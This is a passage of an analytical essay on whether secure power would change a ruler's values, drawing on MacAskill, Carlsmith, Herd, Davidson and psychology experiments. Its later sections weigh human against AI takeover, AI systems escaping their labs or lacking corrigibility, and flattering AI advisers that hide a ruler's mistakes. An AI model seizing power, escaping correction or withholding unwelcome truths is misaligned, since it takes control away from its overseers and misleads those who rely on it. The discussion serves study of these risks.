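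Others might make their values permanent to prove their loyalty. MacAskill imagines a political extremist who makes his support for his party irrevocable to show how deeply he believes in it. MacAskill thinks ordinary people could also face strong pressure to give themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever views their community condemns.

This pressure could be severe among people close to a ruler. Suppose a president governs with nine ministers, and one of them has engineers make his loyalty to her permanent. He is now the only minister she doesn't have to watch. If the other eight don't do the same, they will seem to want to keep the option of betraying her, so even a minister with no such plans has a reason to accept the edit. The ministers might then ask the president to make her own commitment to the constitution permanent, so that she can't sacrifice them later.

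Fixing a preference doesn't settle how to apply it. If the extremist's party splits in two, his permanent loyalty to the party doesn't determine which half to support. But he may choose badly and still be unable to learn from the mistake.

### Small edits that add up

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), describes how someone could give up his deepest values without ever making a choice that seemed to threaten them. In his example, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, as Omohundro would expect. The person then offers him the same amount for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by 1%. This looks like a good deal, since he would still be a pacifist with 99% of his reluctance, and the money could save lives.

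Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance to kill, the lowest level at which he is sure he would keep to his ideals. But the man who decides about the sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism than Gandhi did. Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable dropping five percentage points below his own level, but no further. The 95% version goes down to 90%, the 90% version to 85%, and so on. After 100 pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

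Like the chess robot, each version of Gandhi judged the next pill by the values he had at the time. The original Gandhi lost his pacifism because he didn't control what his later selves would choose. If he had foreseen the whole series, he could have refused the first pill or found a way to prevent his later self from taking the sixth. Whether an agent's values stay fixed or drift therefore depends a good deal on its foresight and its power over its successors.

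Alexander thinks it would be odd to turn down the first pill, which is close to free money. He suggests that Gandhi set a fixed limit, which he calls a "Schelling fence" after the Schelling point, here an arbitrary point that people treat as a special dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. After five pills, the 95% version of Gandhi would want to move the limit to 90%, but the friend would hold him to the original agreement.

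The president might find it even harder to stop. Suppose each edit removes one point of her compassion, out of an initial 100, and gives her an extra hour of work a week. At first she would give up a point for as little as 50 minutes, so she accepts the edit. Once she has lost half her compassion, she cares half as much about losing another point and would give it up for 25 minutes. As long as she values the extra time as much as before, each edit appeals to her more than the last.

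One edit could lead the president to many more even if her values stayed the same between edits. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh discusses "cost-lowering" slopes, on which one step makes the next cheaper. Once the president has built a clinic and trained engineers for the first edit, the hundredth costs very little.

A ruler who wanted to limit how many times she could edit her own values would need somebody who could refuse her, such as AI systems that followed her original order instead of her latest one. But a limit of five edits would also rule out a sixth that restored her sense of guilt after an earlier edit had removed it.

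Limits can also matter to a ruler who never edits herself. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight he wants ten more minutes and reasons that losing ten minutes of sleep won't make any difference. He reasons the same way at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise. His values stay the same throughout, but he gives the next ten minutes much more weight than any later time. In the same way, a president who sincerely intended to restore elections next year could put them off for three centuries.

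### Values in unfamiliar conditions

The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that human values may provide no sensible answer to many of the questions that advanced technology would raise. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he points to two well-known weaknesses of machine learning systems, which often fail in situations unlike the ones they trained on and make strange mistakes when someone designs an input to fool them. He sees no reason to think human values are any different, and suspects that they make sense only within a small range of situations and produce almost random answers outside it.

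Dai gives the example of someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, if nobody ever plans to restart it? Does it matter if the same creatures are living in other copies of the game elsewhere in the galaxy? Leaving the game on could also be wrong, because it might use up resources that could do much more good elsewhere. Most people have no firm intuitions about such questions, but the president might have to decide them every week, and nobody could overrule her.

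Loyal AI systems could make the problem worse while trying to help. Dai fears that they could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. In looking for what the president likes best, the systems might find options that exploit quirks in her motivation, as addictive games do. If she asked for moral advice, she might receive an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a system trying to avoid these effects might be unable to ask for her opinion without changing it.

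People have some protection because they can check their reasoning against their gut feelings. If a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people, horror is a good reason to distrust the theory. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in many surroundings that our ancestors never encountered. Dai agrees that the two can check each other, but notes that both can go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted. He suggests that human persuaders may have got past both checks in Nazism and in cults. An AI system could be far more persuasive than they were.

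It's also unclear what it would mean for values to fail. A program that labels a cat as a dog is wrong about the cat, but if no moral truth exists beyond people's values, it's hard to say what the president is wrong about when she decides that the creatures in the game don't matter. Dai answers that it doesn't seem right to treat near-random responses as somebody's real values. His answer is more convincing if a trivial difference, such as the order of two questions, would have reversed her decision than if she would reach the same decision however her advisers put the question.

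A serious argument could also change her values a great deal without any trickery. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that people hold many of their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, and would have done so whether or not they were true, and conclude that we have reason to doubt those beliefs. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values, and they propose using them to test AI systems. If a system's values went astray in response to these arguments, other things could probably lead it astray too.

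A ruler might fail the same test. Suppose the president reads one of these arguments, decides that her compassion is an accident of evolution with no authority over her, and has it removed. Nobody has deceived her, and she may have made no factual mistake. But the argument would count just as much against her love of power, and she might never think to apply it there.

### Extrapolated volition

People sometimes improve their values by thinking about them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a woman who feels passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she realised it came from wanting to impress a friend, and someone who wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing it is a robot without feelings. A ruler with centuries to live and excellent advisers would have more time to discover such mistakes than anyone has ever had.

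In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this hope into a proposal called "coherent extrapolated volition". A very powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

Under this proposal, the AI only predicts where reflection would lead, so nobody has to edit their mind. The president could read a forecast of what she would believe after a thousand years of careful thought and consider it with her current values. She would avoid Gandhi's problem of later selves who no longer cared. But Yudkowsky meant the AI to extrapolate humanity's wishes, and the president might prefer it to extrapolate only her own.

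One possible objection is that such an AI could push people towards values they don't hold and might hate. One reply is that people's extrapolated wishes would probably include a wish not to be treated that way. This is plausible for most people, but much less so for the president, who has spent her career overriding what others want.

### Whether reflection leads to one place

Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea behind the proposal, that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. His doubts began with how to choose that version. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wanted to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and admitted that he couldn't explain why to anybody with an ordinary brain. The present Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. The larger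 mind may have seen something precious, or it may have gone badly wrong. More information won't show which, because the larger mind already has all of it.

The result may also depend on the order in which a person learns things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose the president will read this novel and also spend a month listening to people whose families died in the takeover. If she reads the novel first, the stories may bore her, whereas if she hears the stories first, the novel may disgust her. If these are two of ten experiences she will have, the ten can come in 3,628,800 different orders, and the novel comes before the stories in half of them. The order of this one pair could therefore divide her possible future selves into two groups, even though all of them had the same ten experiences.

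She could try to solve this by choosing the method of reflection she now thinks best. But some people, including MacAskill's zealot, favour methods that would settle their views before they had learned much. She could instead use whatever method her idealised self would choose, but then she needs to know which idealised self to ask. That self's approval of the method that produced it isn't enough to justify the method. As Carlsmith points out, if he could brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also make them describe the experience as seeing the light. Having people check each step doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the checkers would need checking too.

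The values of different people may end up even further apart than those of different versions of one person. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, considers Yudkowsky's fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Yudkowsky thinks that facts about the world correct an agent's false beliefs but don't correct its goals in the same way. An AI that removed the contradictions from its goals could therefore end up with any of a vast number of different sets of goals. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of humans, who also start with conflicting motives.

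Moral views that agree about everyday life can conflict when someone has the power to act on them fully. A person who wants as much happiness as possible could run a hospital with a person who wants only to minimize suffering. But given control of the universe, the first might fill it with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Selfish aims conflict much sooner, because each person wants good things for themselves.

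If taken far enough, this reasoning would lead each person to distrust everyone else, and then even their own later self after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a much better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he calls the idea that most people's values would converge on reflection a convenient and so far undefended hypothesis.

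Carlsmith hasn't shown that idealised selves would diverge, either. Humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, and many different methods of reflection may lead to similar conclusions. He thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. If nearly all of them rejected something, he would have a good reason to reject it now. The president's possible selves might agree that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong but disagree about who should own the galaxy.

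Carlsmith ends by treating his hypothetical selves as advisers. He can listen to any of them, but none has the final say, and he has to choose for himself what kind of person to become. That seems reasonable for a private person, but when the president does it, billions of people have to live with her choice.

### The ruler's dilemma

If the president blocks every change to her values, she can't correct her mistakes, but if she allows every change, she may slide as Gandhi did or fall for a bad argument. She might try to protect her most important values and keep thinking about the rest, which is sensible if she is right about the important ones. But the more certain she feels about a value, the riskier it seems to reflect on it, so she would tend to protect the beliefs she had never seriously questioned.

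People who want to improve their values are also at a disadvantage against people who don't. Dai points out that someone who thinks their values are already complete can have an AI block every message that might change those values, but someone who wants to improve can't do this without possibly losing messages they need.

One ruler who fixes his values permanently could decide what a whole group of rulers ends up believing. Suppose nine people rule together forever. They begin with different views, and every ten years one of them, picked at random, adopts the view of another. If one of the nine has made his view permanent, the group can settle only on that view, because he can win over the others but will never change his own mind. The others could change their views for thousands of years and still end up sharing his. If two members had fixed opposing views, the group would never settle.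 Real people don't adopt views at random, and a strong enough argument might keep the other eight from ever agreeing with him.

### Telling drift from reflection

The ruler could escape the dilemma if she could tell reflection from drift and block only the drift. The usual definitions don't let her do this, because the same change can count as both. For example, a slave-owner who becomes an abolitionist after years of argument is grateful for a change that would have horrified him when he was younger.

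The table shows how three possible tests apply to three changes in the president's mind. In the first, she learns that 40,000 people starved because officials hid the harvest figures, and decides that her censorship was a mistake. In the second, engineers make her certain that her constitution is just. In the third, ten years of conversation with a charming AI adviser leave her thinking that people with ordinary minds hardly matter.

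| Test | Famine figures | Certainty edit | Charming adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would she have approved beforehand? | No | Yes | No |
| Could the same process have given her the opposite view? | Not easily, since it depended on the figures | Yes | Probably, if the adviser had argued the other side |

Her approval afterwards is worthless as a test, because she approves of everything. Asking her beforehand gives the wrong answer in both cases, since she would accept the certainty edit and refuse the famine figures. The last test works best. Carlsmith considers a version of it, in which persuasion looks suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content, but he also sees its limits. People become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. Some manipulative messages also work only because of their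 content, so the test would miss them.

The president could also start several copies from an old scan of herself and give them the same evidence in different orders, with different advisers. A regime might check its AI judges in a similar way. If nearly all the copies gave up censorship but only those who had met the charming adviser lost interest in ordinary people, she would have a reason to trust the first change and doubt the second. But the copies, like the judges, could all share a flaw. The test also works badly for questions on which her reflection would not lead to a single answer.

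Someone would have to carry out these tests and act on the results. The president could do it herself, but an edit might remove her willingness to do so. AI systems that followed her would accept whatever she had become, and the stored judge might veto every change, including an end to censorship.

A ruler's subjects can't see into her mind, but they could ask whether bad news reaches her, whether she hears from critics, and whether her engineers can undo an edit. They might not much care whether a change was faithful to her earlier values. They would be better off if a faulty edit happened to make her generous, and might be worse off if she reflected flawlessly on cruel values. An outside panel with access to her scans could run the tests for them, but she would have to let it in and keep obeying it after she stopped agreeing with it.

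## Whether secure power would make rulers better or worse

A ruler with secure power can shut out critics and inspectors, so her subjects depend heavily on her character. Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, but every ruler he could have studied was at some risk of losing power, and a ruler with nothing to fear might become better instead.

### The case that security improves rulers

In the LessWrong forum post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd argues that secure power would probably "purify" the person who held it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) The post grew out of a debate with another user who expected such rulers to do terrible things. Herd thinks most people are basically good, meaning they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He also thinks circumstances shape character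 a great deal, so people who are safe and comfortable behave better and gradually become better, and a ruler with loyal ASI and no rivals would be safer than anyone has ever been.

Fear explains some of the cruelty of past rulers. Most monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. In the first weeks of her takeover, the president has a reason to jail a popular general, who might lead the army against her. Once AI systems have replaced the army, he can't hurt her, and she gains nothing by keeping him in jail.

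Greed explains more of it. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour and would have become poor by freeing them, and Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the people of the Congo for rubber. A ruler whose machines could produce almost anything wouldn't need to exploit anyone, and she would give up very little by being generous. Suppose her economy produces a million times what her subjects need to live well, and she cares about them just enough to give them one part in ten thousand. They would receive a hundred times what they need. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* also suggests that such abundance might leave most people all right even under an extreme dictatorship.

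Herd blames ignorance too. He estimates that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, though he says the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler didn't want but accepted. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that he crippled production in later years, and then killed himself in disgrace. An honest and very able AI adviser could have told Khrushchev at the start that the promise was impossible.

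The same adviser could help a ruler to improve. People would call her a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd expects her to ask the AI whether they had a point. She would have centuries to think about the answers, and no rival could exploit her admitting a mistake. Herd expects most people to reach roughly the same conclusions on reflection, the assumption Carlsmith called undefended. Herd also thinks that most people would rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

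Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90–99%, and the chance that a truly horrible person takes control at 1–10%. He says that his uncertainty is large, that concentrating power isn't safe, and that he would rather slow AI down. But he thinks having many rivals, each with AI that could invent new weapons, might be worse than having one ruler, because they would all stay frightened and a single vicious one could do enormous damage. Defenders would also have powerful AI, and might cure an engineered virus or shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd answers that they would need a defence against every kind of weapon, including those nobody has thought of yet.

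### Whether cruelty needs a practical reason

A commenter compared Herd's argument to saying that "real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter said that most people get chances to snatch a weaker person's purse, and decent people don't take them. On this view, someone who hurts others for a small profit is already what most people mean by evil, whether or not he would also do it for nothing. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism.

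That is a fair answer about profit, but abundance doesn't satisfy every motive. Suppose the president wants a journalist who once mocked her to beg for forgiveness on television. More factories can't produce a substitute, because she wants that particular man to do it. Sexual abuse and religious persecution can also continue in a rich country. Plenty of safe, wealthy people still worry about what others think of them. Herd lists a ruler's desire for adulation among the risks, but he expects forced praise to lose its appeal.

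He also says that in every historical example he has come across, the people in power caused suffering mainly for practical reasons. His evidence is thin, since everything he knows about Russian serfdom, his main example, comes from asking two AI models.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) collect evidence that points the other way. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. The executions may have frightened other plotters, but that wouldn't explain why he kept watching the film.

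A ruler can also feel strong empathy for some people and none for others. The president might make 49,990,000 citizens rich and happy and torment the 10,000 who resisted the takeover. Her goodwill would far exceed her malice in total, but that wouldn't help the 10,000. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium while he held absolute power in the Congo. Rubber profits explain much of the difference in how he treated the two peoples, and racism probably explains some of it, but the Belgians also had a parliament that could refuse him.

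### Who would end up in charge

Even if secure power improved the average person, it might not go to an average person. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have the four "dark tetrad" traits. Althaus and Baumann describe these as Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). MacAskill thinks such a dictator would be more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

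How much this matters depends on how strongly the struggle for power favours such people. Suppose 1% of the population would torture their enemies for fun if they could. The table shows the chance that the ruler is one of them.

| How much likelier they are than others to gain control | Chance that the ruler is one of them |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 1% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50% |

Herd believes that powerful people are only modestly worse than average, and his range of 1–10% would fit the first two rows. Nobody has measured the real figure. Althaus and Baumann say only that people with these traits might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

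They also report that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic, and have no established treatment. This counts against the hope that such a ruler would mellow. Safety may calm a frightened ruler, but it wouldn't remove a sadist's reason for hurting people. If the president were a sadist, she could have her engineers remove the trait, but she might not want to lose something she enjoyed.

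Some autocrats have governed fairly well. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain. They also warn that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. These examples show that great power doesn't make everyone cruel. But most of the five received their office from a predecessor, a party or voters, while the president had to cancel an election to keep hers.

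An AI-enabled takeover might also favour a different kind of person. Stalin had to outmanoeuvre other politicians for years and make thousands of officials obey him. Someone who took power through AI, such as the head of an AI project who saw the opportunity first, might need fewer followers and less appetite for dominating people, but would need more technical foresight and a better grasp of the stakes.

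This is plausible for some routes to power. It applies less to a president, who has come through years of party politics. It may not apply much to people who build hidden loyalties either, since they have to deceive colleagues for a long time. Foresight and cruelty can go together. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are manipulative and feel no guilt but control their impulses well, so they stay out of prison and go undiagnosed. Such people might be very well suited to patient, secret technical work.

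A takeover requires someone who is willing to seize power as well as able to. Suppose ten heads of AI projects could each seize control, and eight refuse because they think it would be wrong. The ruler will then be one of the other two, however thoughtful the ten are as a group. A decent person might still go ahead if she became convinced that someone worse would otherwise win. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes how its author used to think the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but came to expect so much chaos that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power".

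### Improvement without pressure

MacAskill also worried that a dictator never has to defend her moral views to anyone who disagrees. Herd replies that an honest AI could supply the arguments, but she wouldn't have to listen to them. People often change their minds because something has gone wrong in their lives or because others keep challenging them, and the president could avoid both. A three-year-old whose AI granted every wish, and who faced difficulties only when he asked for them, probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult.

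Herd's argument relies on the length of time available, because he finds it hard to believe that a ruler would never get bored or curious enough to try something better. Suppose the president has a 1% chance each year of asking her AI to help her become a better person. She then has a 95% chance of asking within 300 years. But suppose she also has a 2% chance each year of editing her mind in a way that stops her from ever wanting to ask, such as by removing her capacity for boredom. The chance that she ever asks then falls to about one in three, however long she lives.

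Her subjects may not have centuries to wait, either. Herd concedes that the transition could be rough and says he is mainly interested in the eventual outcome. He doubts that a secure ruler would bind herself permanently, because she would give up some of her freedom. But she would make many of her lasting decisions early, when she had only just finished fighting for power. These include how to divide up the galaxy and what her digital citizens will want. Even if she later became wiser, she might be unable to undo them without great harm.

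MacAskill adds that a dictatorship loses the gains from trade between moral views. Suppose one group cares mostly about preserving wilderness and another about creating as many happy people as possible. If they share power, they could agree to protect the Earth and settle other planets, and each would get most of what it wanted. If the president holds all the power and cares about neither goal, the groups have nothing to offer her.

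### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested what power does to people, mostly by asking them to remember having it. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody (the high-power group) or somebody had power over them (the low-power group), then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of the high-power group drew the E facing the right way for themselves, and so backwards for anyone looking at them, compared with 12% of the low-power group. In two further experiments, people in the high-power group were more likely to forget that others didn't know what they knew.

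The forehead result has not replicated well. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the study, in the Many Labs 3 project (2016), and records it as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and adapted it for online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The original percentages give an odds ratio between 3 and 4, or a little under 0.3 with the groups compared the other way round, and the new interval excludes an effect that large in either direction.

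Lammers and colleagues suggest that recalling power affects people only if the memory comes easily, so the method may work in some groups and fail in others. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out that experimenters also don't control how people remember. Someone who dwells on the details of the scene may be practising the skill that the next task measures.

*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the effect of power depends on the person's "moral identity", meaning how important being a moral person is to them. In an experiment, 102 students wrote about having power or about an ordinary day, and could then each take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the pool ran out, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points,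 whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern.

Power made the more moral students less selfish, which makes this the most encouraging experiment for Herd. But because power made the other students more selfish, the experiment also makes the selection of rulers more important.

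In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had leaders decide how much real money they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could choose options that earned them more but shrank the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this if they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone.

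These two papers reach different conclusions about whether good character protects people from being corrupted by power. DeCelles and colleagues looked at one decision that participants made after writing a short essay, while Bendahan and colleagues watched people use actual authority repeatedly, which is closer to ruling. But the sums of money were still small, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether anyone eventually improved.

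### Flattering advisers

Herd's case also depends on the ruler listening to honest advice. *On power and its corrupting effects* (2023), a review of the research, reports that people with power tend to discount advice because they are overconfident. It also links power to relying on stereotypes and trusting others less. The president might find a superintelligent adviser with a long record of being right harder to ignore than a human one, but would still have to want its advice.

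She might prefer an adviser that flattered her. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The study also included two experiments with 1,604 participants, in one of which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

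Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people preferred a flattering chatbot to one that challenged them, but short conversations with the flattering one made their views more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one had the opposite effect.

Herd accepts that current AI flatters people, but he doesn't think this will last. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to be very good at telling truth from fantasy, so he expects it to flatter its ruler only if she asks. She would remember giving an order like "Soften your framings", which would make it harder to fool herself than if she had just avoided thinking about something. Herd considers giving such an order an act of weakness, and he thinks someone bold enough to seize power would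 be unlikely to do it.

But the president could get a flatterer without ordering one. Suppose her engineers offer her five versions of her adviser every year, and she keeps the one whose advice seems best to her. If she is like the people in these experiments, she will tend to pick the version that agrees with her and sincerely believe it is the wisest. After twenty years, she may have an adviser that can detect her mistakes but has learned not to mention them. Herd's argument about AI's competence doesn't rule this out, since a system can be competent enough to find the truth and still not report it. He admits in a footnote that leaders collect sycophants, avoid people who raise painful questions, and might well tell their AI to flatter them.

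The experiments measured what people said they would do after brief conversations. Most participants had friends and colleagues who might later tell them they were wrong, but the president may have nobody like that.

### How far the evidence reaches

The power studied in laboratory experiments is very mild. In *Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming*, 256 people wrote about having power over someone or being in someone else's power. They rated their power in the remembered situation on a scale from 1 (absolutely powerless) to 9 (absolutely powerful). The high-power group averaged 6.22 and the low-power group 3.41. Even the high-power group was mostly remembering something well short of absolute power, and had no power over anyone in the room. Researchers still use this method. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026), for example, asked participants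 for an essay of about 200 words.

Past dictators had far more power, but not the kind that Herd has in mind.

| | Person in an experiment | Past dictator | Secure ruler with loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long power lasts | Usually minutes or hours | About 12 years on average | Perhaps centuries |
| Danger in losing it | None | Prison, torture or death | Hardly any chance of losing it |
| What abuse can bring | A little money | Wealth, labour and safety | Mostly personal satisfaction |
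| Who gives advice | Usually nobody | Officials who may be afraid | Honest or flattering AI, as she prefers |

Like the secure ruler, Bendahan's leaders didn't have to fear a coup. They abused their power anyway, which suggests that safety alone isn't enough to prevent abuse. But they could still earn more by leaving their followers with less, and Herd's argument depends on removing that temptation as well. Researchers could test this by letting leaders raise their followers' pay at no cost to themselves. Herd's view would be more plausible if nearly all of them did so and kept doing so for months. It would be less plausible if many kept their followers poor for no gain, or gave up their own money to humiliate a follower who had criticised them.

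Scholars could look for evidence by comparing how the same ruler behaved in safer and more dangerous years. Stalin had beaten his main rivals in the party by the end of the 1920s, but his Great Terror, which MacAskill says killed about a million people, began in 1936. This is some evidence against the idea that rulers become gentler as their rivals disappear. Herd could reply that Stalin never felt safe because he still expected war and saw plots everywhere. That may be true, but then security would make rulers gentler only if they also felt secure, and some people stay suspicious whatever the evidence. Records of autocrats who eased repression after a threat had passed, without pressure from abroad or from their own people, would support Herd.

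Evidence about advisers may come sooner, because heads of governments and large companies can already consult AI. Researchers could offer them a candid version and a flattering one, then check which they still used a year later and whether the candid one had ever changed a decision. As for selection, Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolent traits that clever people can't cheat, perhaps drawing on the judgement of former colleagues. If people who run AI projects scored about the same as everyone else, that would weaken MacAskill's worry about who would take power, though the most worrying people might refuse to take the test.

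## Whether human rulers would be better than AI rulers

Suppose the president's AI systems had disobeyed her in the first week and kept the country for themselves. Many people would think this worse than her rule, however badly she behaved, because she is at least human. They assume that a human ruler keeps something an AI ruler lacks, such as affection for other people. But an AI system might have that too, and the president might edit it out of herself. Comparing the two rulers is therefore a way to test how much it matters for a ruler to remain human.

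### Why an AI ruler might be less bad

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Forethought labelled it a "rough research note" and said it was less confident in the methods and conclusions.

Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average human. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often profit from selfishness during their lives. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system much more closely than a society can watch its members, even monitoring some of its thinking. Davidson described the models of early 2025 as humble, cooperative and kind, and he expected future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

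*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the earlier version on the LessWrong forum, said that developers only reward AI systems for "being nice". The later version changed this to "appearing nice", which matters because developers can directly observe only how a system appears.

A person or AI system that takes over the world is unlikely to be an average one. Callous and manipulative people are more likely to try, and a human ruler might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But if an AI system takes over, its developers must have failed at something important, and its values may be bad too.

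He also puts a lot of weight on competence. A human ruler might start a disastrous conflict by mishandling a threat, but an AI able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make that mistake. He accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well.

### A worked example of selection

Davidson illustrates the effect of selection with a graph, and the following invented numbers show how it works. Each possible ruler has a score for how good their values are by human standards. Human scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people score between −1 and 1. AI scores average 1, on the assumption that AI systems are nicer, but their standard deviation is 3, because nobody knows much about what values future systems will have. In this example, only those scoring below −1 would seize power.

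About 16% of the humans and 25% of the AI systems fall below that line. Those humans average about −1.5, and those AI systems about −2.8. The AI group had a better average than the human group before selection, but it has a worse one afterwards because its scores extend much lower.

Davidson thinks a cut-off like this is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends only partly on their long-term goals. A person with horrible goals may still respect the law, while a kind person who cares only about results may think taking over is the best way to help everybody. For an AI system, he thinks the main question is whether it is "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers could make an AI kind but fail to make it corrigible. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* imagined an AI that escapes from its laboratory to save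 the animals.

The example can allow for this with a correlation between bad values and seizing power. A correlation of 1 means that values decide the matter completely, and 0 means that they make no difference. The average score of those who seize power is then

starting average − correlation × spread × selection strength

Selection strength is how many spreads below average the group would fall if values decided everything. In the first example it was about 1.53 for humans and 1.27 for AI systems. Keeping those figures means that 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems still seize power. With a correlation of 0.8 for humans and 0.3 for AI systems, the averages become

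humans: 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 1.53 ≈ −1.2

AI systems: 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.27 ≈ −0.1

| Correlation for humans | Correlation for AI systems | Average human ruler | Average AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The answer depends on the AI correlation, which nobody has measured. If the human correlation stays at 0.8, human rulers are again better once the AI correlation passes about 0.6. It could well be that high, because developers who failed to make a system corrigible may have failed to make it kind for the same reason. Davidson expects only a moderate connection.

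Averages also don't show how likely the worst outcomes are. In the third row of the table, an AI ruler has about a one in six chance of scoring below −3, compared with less than one in a hundred for a human ruler. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a catastrophe might therefore choose the human, despite the lower average.

But the bell curves may misrepresent the worst cases. An AI that cares about something pointless might kill everyone and leave a universe with nothing good or bad in it. A sadistic human could fill the world with suffering, which most people would consider worse than nothing. The comparison then depends on how likely each outcome is and how much worse a universe full of suffering would be than an empty one.

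### Whether AI systems are as nice as they seem

Davidson's lean also depends on AI systems starting with better values on average. If their average in the example were 0 instead of 1, the third row would give about −1.1 for AI rulers and −1.2 for human ones, and the difference would almost disappear.

Some early experiments supported his premise. Commenters on the LessWrong version quoted one in which the language model GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for humans. In another experiment, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet built cooperative communities over several generations, while copies of GPT-4o ended up refusing to help one another. These models are now long out of date. The commenter who collected the results pointed out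 that they also had no use for money, so they lost nothing by being generous.

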